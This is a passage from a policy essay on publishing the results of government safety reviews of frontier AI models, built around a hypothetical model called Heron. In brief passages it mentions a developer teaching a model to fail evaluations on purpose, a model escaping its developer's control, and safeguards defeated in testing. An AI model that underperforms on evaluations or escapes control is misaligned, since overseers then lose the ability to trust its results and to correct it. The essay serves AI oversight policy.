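| To prevent panic | Bank ratings | News that could itself cause the failure |
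| To protect commercial information | Drug rejection letters | Unannounced products, methods and formulas |
| To protect dangerous knowledge | Nuclear security exercises | Details that would help an attacker |

The argument that secrecy encourages honest reports is strong for individual employees, and moderately strong for a developer that shows officials something it could have hidden. It is stronger under a voluntary system like the American one. Restaurant inspectors, by contrast, can post a grade without the restaurant's permission. When a law guarantees officials access to a developer, they depend less on its goodwill, so this is a much weaker reason to withhold a review's outcome.

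Preventing panic is a poor reason to hide a verdict on one model, though it could justify a short delay if many hospitals or banks relied on Heron and needed a few days to switch.

Commercial secrecy is a better reason to withhold findings, but only part of it still applies after a model is released. Once Heron is on sale, Larkfield can reasonably keep its training methods secret, but not the model's existence. A drug company whose rejected product may never reach the market has a stronger interest in long-term confidentiality than a developer whose model is already in use.

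The four industries offer little guidance on dangerous knowledge, which is probably the strongest reason for secrecy in AI. Nuclear power is a closer comparison. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stages mock attacks on power stations to test their guards. It keeps secret how the attackers got in, and if an exercise exposes a serious weakness, it has the plant strengthen its defences before the inspectors leave. Congress requires a yearly report on the exercises in classified and unclassified versions, so the public can read the overall results without learning how to break into a particular plant. An AI regulator could do the same, publishing the number of Heron's successful attacks but keeping the instructions for them secret.

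## Choosing how much of a review to publish

An agency that has reviewed Heron can decide separately whether to publish the fact that the review took place, the criteria, the outcome, the reasons and the detailed findings. The case for secrecy is weakest for the review's existence and strongest for the detailed findings, and much of it no longer applies once the model is on sale.

### The fact of a review, and the criteria

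Even a one-line announcement can hurt Larkfield if it comes before release. If officials say in October that they are examining Heron, competitors learn that a new model is nearly ready and may bring forward their own launches. Officials can avoid this by waiting until the day Heron goes on sale. Larkfield might prefer that they never mention the review, because customers would ask how Heron did, but customers' interest in the result is a reason to publish.

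If officials publish their criteria, developers may train for the test. Suppose officials try 100 harmful requests on Heron, and Larkfield has learned 60 of them in advance. If Larkfield trains Heron to refuse those 60, and the safeguards block 70 percent of the other 40, Heron scores 88 instead of 70. Officials therefore have to keep the requests secret and replace any that leak.

An agency can still announce that it asks whether a model breaks into a defended network in more than 5 percent of attempts, without describing the network. In the Homeland Security News Wire piece, Londoño similarly accepts targeted restrictions on details that would help an attacker but sees no justification for hiding the criteria or the definition of a "covered model". A developer could aim for 4.9 percent, and the rule has worked if it gets there by making Heron less dangerous. But if it teaches Heron to fail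 on purpose, officials need better tests, and hiding the 5 percent figure would not help them much.

### The outcome

A published outcome may be wrong. In the earlier example of 100 reviewed models, nine of the 17 that officials flagged were sound, and an immediate announcement would have unfairly harmed their developers. Suppose officials retest those 17 with a second, independent test that has the same error rates. On average, it would flag 6.4 of the eight flawed models again, but only 0.9 of the nine sound ones. About 88 percent of the models flagged twice would have a serious flaw, compared with 47 percent of those flagged by the first test. The second test would also miss an average of 1.6 flawed models, so officials should investigate when the tests disagree instead of passing the model.

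This is a good argument for waiting until officials have checked a result and heard the company's reply, but not for waiting indefinitely. American law keeps disciplinary hearings against audit firms private unless the parties agree to open them, so an accused firm has a reason to prolong its case while clients who don't know about it keep paying the firm. A Senate bill from September 2025 would make these hearings public by default, according to congress.wiki, an unofficial site that tracks legislation. An AI agency could set a limit of 60 days after the first adverse finding, then publish the outcome and mark it "disputed" if the company still objects.

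Thieves can learn a good deal about Heron's abilities from Larkfield's advertising, even if officials avoid calling Heron dangerous for fear of telling thieves which parameters to steal. If a review flags Heron as dangerous, officials might be justified in delaying publication for a few weeks while Larkfield improves its security, but not in withholding the finding permanently.

The harder objection is that companies will stop cooperating. Under a voluntary system, Larkfield can decline to submit Heron if it expects a bad result to become public. Experience from 2024 suggests that this risk is manageable, at least when the stakes are modest. The American and British institutes published joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 soon after release, although the American agreements did not require publication. The American testers reported that publicly known methods had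 defeated Claude's safeguards in most of the cases they tried, and that o1 solved 45 percent of 40 public hacking challenges, compared with 35 percent for the best of the other models they tested. Both companies continued to work with the American institute. But neither report delayed a launch, so these cases are weak evidence of how a company would react to a finding that might.

If the law guarantees access, the objection is much weaker, although staff may still be less candid. Officials can protect candour by keeping interviews and internal documents confidential while publishing their own conclusion.

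Customers can use that conclusion. Londoño points out that when a product built on a model fails, a public evaluation helps the business offering the product work out whether the model caused the failure. Tam, in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, already advises such businesses to check what their contracts require of AI developers on safety and reporting. A hospital that knew Larkfield had promised to limit Heron to approved customers could write that promise into its contract.

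### Reasons and findings

Published reasons can reveal trade secrets. If officials explained that Heron became good at hacking because of an unusual set of training exercises, competitors could copy the exercises. But officials can usually justify a decision about a model without explaining how it gained an ability. They can report what Heron did, how often, and what Larkfield changed as a result.

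The right amount of detail also depends on what a reader could do with it. Officials can safely write that Heron's safeguards failed in 10 percent of attempts. Adding that this happened when users divided a request into innocent-looking parts would give attackers a useful hint, so officials should withhold that detail until Larkfield has fixed the fault. They should withhold the exact requests for longer, because those may also work on other companies' models.

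Some findings never become safe to publish. A software flaw loses most of its value to attackers once users have installed a fix, and security researchers commonly give a manufacturer 90 days before they release the details. No such fix exists for a working biological weapon recipe. Officials should therefore set a date for reconsidering findings that a fix can make safe, and say openly that they intend to withhold the others permanently.

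Outsiders cannot judge a review if they never see any of its questions. An agency with 200 tests could publish the oldest 100 each year, except any that would be dangerous to release, and write 100 new ones. No published test would have been in use for more than two years. This would be expensive, but it would let outside researchers discover, for example, that a supposedly difficult hacking test had an obvious shortcut.

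### Who decides what to remove

The July text of the FRONTIER Act in the U.S. House of Representatives has the most detailed redaction rules of the American proposals. If Larkfield were a "very large" developer, it would hire an outside verifier to report at least every six months. The verifier would send each report to Larkfield and the under secretary of commerce at the same time, so Larkfield could not soften the text before officials read it. Within 30 days, Larkfield would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

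It could remove only what was reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, its methods of preventing risk, public safety, national security or personal privacy, and it would have to describe and justify the removals. The US attorney general, or a state attorney general who had joined the system, could challenge a redaction as too broad. The under secretary would then have 30 days to decide, and could read the full report privately. Journalists and researchers could not bring such a challenge. They also could not get the report through a Freedom of Information Act request, because the bill exempts the government's copies.

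The bill also has two gaps in what must be published, and they matter more than its list of permitted redactions. After the verifier reports a fault, Larkfield has 14 days to explain how it will respond, and the verifier then has seven days to judge whether that response is adequate. This judgement goes to the under secretary, but nobody has to publish it, so the public could read about a fault in Heron and not learn whether Larkfield had dealt with it. The verifier must also alert officials within seven days of deciding that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. Nobody has to publish that alert either, so a reassuring report could stay on Larkfield's website for months after the verifier had abandoned its main conclusion.

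Emergency orders have a similar gap. The commerce secretary would have to publish a final order halting a model and explain any redactions. A provisional order, which can last 45 days, would go to congressional committees within three days but would not have to be published. If Larkfield fixed the problem and the secretary lifted the order, the secretary would have to publish the reasons for lifting it. But if the order expired, customers might never learn why Heron had been unavailable for six weeks.

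*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, predicts an "unprepared, underpowered office". If that is right, many excessive redactions would probably remain even under good rules, because the office would struggle to apply them. Rep. Trahan's revised text may change some of these provisions.

In Europe, the company has more say over what is published. Under the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a company gives the AI Office a detailed report on each of its most advanced models. It publishes a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it need not do so for a model that is at least as safe as one it has already assessed. It can remove material that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and the code does not require it to explain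 each removal publicly. The summary must still describe in general terms the results of the company's risk assessment and the protections it has adopted, but this is the company's account of its own work, not the AI Office's assessment.

California also requires companies to justify their redactions. But Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

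A better rule would combine the American explanations with the practice of Europe's drug regulator, which makes the final decision on redactions itself. Larkfield would give a reason for each redaction it proposed, and officials would accept or reject the redaction before publication. This would take staff time, but it would prevent Larkfield from treating an embarrassing sentence as a trade secret.

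### Six ways to publish

A redacted report is only one possible design:

| Design | What the public would learn about Heron | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public register | Dates, outcome and any conditions | Too brief to show how good the review was |
| Redacted report | Most of the reasons and some of the evidence | Someone may remove too much |
| Delayed release | Details that are no longer dangerous | Too late for early customers |
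| Full report to legislators or an inspector general | Nothing directly | The public must trust those readers |
| Outside auditor's opinion | An independent judgement in a standard form | Auditors need an agreed standard |
| Aggregate statistics | How often models fail, but not whether Heron did | Small totals may mislead or identify a company |

A public register is cheap, and it makes omissions easy to spot if it has an entry for each model. The FRONTIER Act's register would list only the large developers that had filed a company statement, so a reader could find Larkfield there but not Heron.

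**Delayed release** can give a company a reason to fix faults. The American board that inspects audit firms keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private for a year, and permanently if the firm corrects them to the board's satisfaction. This would be reasonable for weak locks at Larkfield's data centre but not for Heron's outcome, because customers would be relying on the model during that year.

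**Reports to legislators** on export controls, a related field, already work this way. An August 2025 law requires reports to Congress that include the date, place and result of checks on how buyers use controlled goods. Most of the details are exempt from public disclosure, according to BillTrack50, a legislation-tracking site. If members of both parties receive the same report on Heron, an administration will find it harder to hide favouritism. But legislators have little time and may not be able to discuss what they read.

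An inspector general, a government watchdog with some independence from the officials it examines, could compare a random sample of register entries with the secret files each year and publish the number that did not match. This would give the public some evidence of how accurate the short entries are without revealing the files.

**An auditor's opinion** may soon be easier to obtain. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that in September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that relies partly on internal and external auditors. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external auditors. Neither report mentions a duty to publish the auditors' conclusions.

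Financial auditors are a useful model for such opinions. They can approve a company's accounts, approve them with exceptions, reject them, or decline to give an opinion because they could not get enough evidence. An AI auditor who never received a version of Heron without safeguards should be able to publicly decline for the same reason. But financial auditors compare accounts with detailed rules, and Khan warns that the methods that third-party AI audits would depend on do not yet exist. Until they do, an auditor can more easily confirm that Larkfield followed its own safety plan than that the plan was any good, and should state in a published opinion which of the two it covers.

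**Aggregate statistics** suit information that could identify an individual. Under California's law, for example, the attorney general reports each year on whistleblowers' disclosures in anonymised form, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. Statistics on reviews would be most useful if they included the share of flagged models that companies released anyway, since that share determines how much an outsider can infer from a release. But there are so few frontier developers that a report that one of two models failed this quarter would lead people to guess which one, and wrong guesses could harm the company that passed.

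These designs work best together. For every released model, officials could publish a register entry immediately and a redacted report within a month or two. The inspector general would receive the full file, and an annual table would cover models not yet released.

### Notices of training, and models that nobody releases

A notice that training is about to start needs separate treatment, because there is no outcome to publish yet. If officials published Heron's notice on 15 March, competitors would learn its size and likely release date more than six months early. If the notice named the data centre, thieves would know which site to target.

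Some people would still want notices published immediately, so that campaigners for a slower pace could object before a run began and employees could notice if a run they knew about was missing. Employees could still do this if notices were published later, but campaigners would lose the chance to object beforehand. A reasonable compromise is to publish the main facts on the day the model is released, or one year after pretraining ends if the company has not released it by then. In the meantime, officials could report every six months how many notices they had received, in broad size bands. If a company announces a run itself, officials have little reason to keep the existence of its notice secret.

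The one-year limit matters because a rule tied only to release may never take effect. The FRONTIER Act would let a company postpone its public report on a model that it supplies under security-related confidentiality obligations, provided officials receive the report. The company could wait until it deploys the model without those obligations, which might never happen. A model that never left the company would not need a public report.

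What officials should publish depends on why there was no release:

- If Larkfield cancels Heron before training, it is enough to include the notice in the totals, because there is no model to worry about.
- If Larkfield trains Heron but uses it only internally, Heron should get an ordinary register entry after a year, including the outcome of any review. The public has no product to examine but could still suffer if someone stole the model or it escaped Larkfield's control.
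- If Larkfield sells a smaller model trained on Heron's answers, Heron's entry should appear when the smaller model goes on sale, since customers may inherit some of Heron's faults.
- If officials forbid the release, they should publish the order and their reasons promptly, even though this reveals that Heron exists. Otherwise nobody outside could check whether they had used their power fairly.

If a model's existence is a military secret, officials should give its entry to legislators and include it in a public count of withheld entries.

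### A public entry for Heron

Suppose Larkfield finishes pretraining Heron on 5 July 2028 and plans to release it on 1 February 2029. Officials examine the model from 30 October to 22 December. Their published criterion requires extra safeguards if a model breaks into a defended test network without human help in more than 5 percent of attempts.

Heron succeeds in 14 of its first 100 attempts. Officials send this result to Larkfield in confidence, and Larkfield's engineers find that someone had left a password exposed in four of the successful attempts. Officials discard those four, leaving ten successes in 96 attempts, or about 10 percent. If officials had published the first figure, they would have had to correct it, though both figures exceed the limit.

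Larkfield adds a safeguard and agrees to offer the unprotected version only to approved security firms. In a new test, three of 300 attempts with the protected version succeed. If the true success rate were 5 percent, officials would expect about 15 successes, so three is good evidence that the safeguard works against the methods they tried.

Larkfield asks officials to withhold the design of the safeguard, the names of the approved firms and both success rates. Officials agree to the first two requests. They reject the third, because the rates would embarrass Larkfield but would not tell an attacker how to do anything. They also withhold the layout of the test network, which they want to use again. On release day, they publish this entry:

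| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Review | Heron, by Larkfield. Reviewed 30 October to 22 December 2028. Released 1 February 2029. |
| Criteria | Extra safeguards required above 5% success in unaided attempts to enter a defended network. |
| Outcome | Over the limit at first. Cleared with a new safeguard; unprotected version for approved security firms only. |
| Reasons | 10 successes in 96 valid attempts before the safeguard, 3 in 300 after it. Other dangers not tested. |
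| Findings | Safeguard design, test network and attack records withheld. Inspector general has the full file. Next disclosure decision: 1 February 2030. |

The entry contains no instructions for an attack, but it would let outsiders see that Larkfield had broken a condition if an ordinary customer obtained the unprotected version in March. Without the words "Other dangers not tested", a reader might assume that officials had cleared Heron of helping with biological weapons.

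The notice would appear in a separate list on the same day, showing when Larkfield filed it, whether it was on time, and that the run was above 10^26 FLOP. Officials could leave out the data centre permanently.

### Signs that a system is failing

Outsiders can learn a good deal from a register once it has a few dozen entries. Several patterns should worry them:

- **No published outcome is ever negative.** If officials flagged 17 percent of models, as in the earlier example, the chance of no flags among ten models would be about 16 percent. Among 20 it would be only 2 percent. Companies may have fixed faults before submitting their models, so the register should distinguish models that passed at once from those that passed after changes.
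- **The reasons never vary.** Some standard wording is useful, but if a reader could swap the reasons for Heron and a competitor's model without noticing, officials are probably not explaining their decisions. The numbers and conditions should differ from one model to another.
- **Exceptions have no explanation.** Officials may have a good reason to skip a test, extend a deadline or let a flagged model go on sale. If they do not publish even a general reason, outsiders cannot distinguish an emergency from a favour. Several unexplained exceptions for one company would deserve an inspector general's attention.
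- **Only companies that passed announce their results.** The public then hears a series of successes, however many models failed. Drug companies' selective accounts of their rejection letters show how misleading this can be. The remedy is for the agency to publish every outcome itself, in the same form and on the same schedule.

Anyone can also compare the register with the advanced models on sale. If 12 models above the threshold reached the market in a year and the register lists 9, officials should be able to explain why the other 3 are missing.
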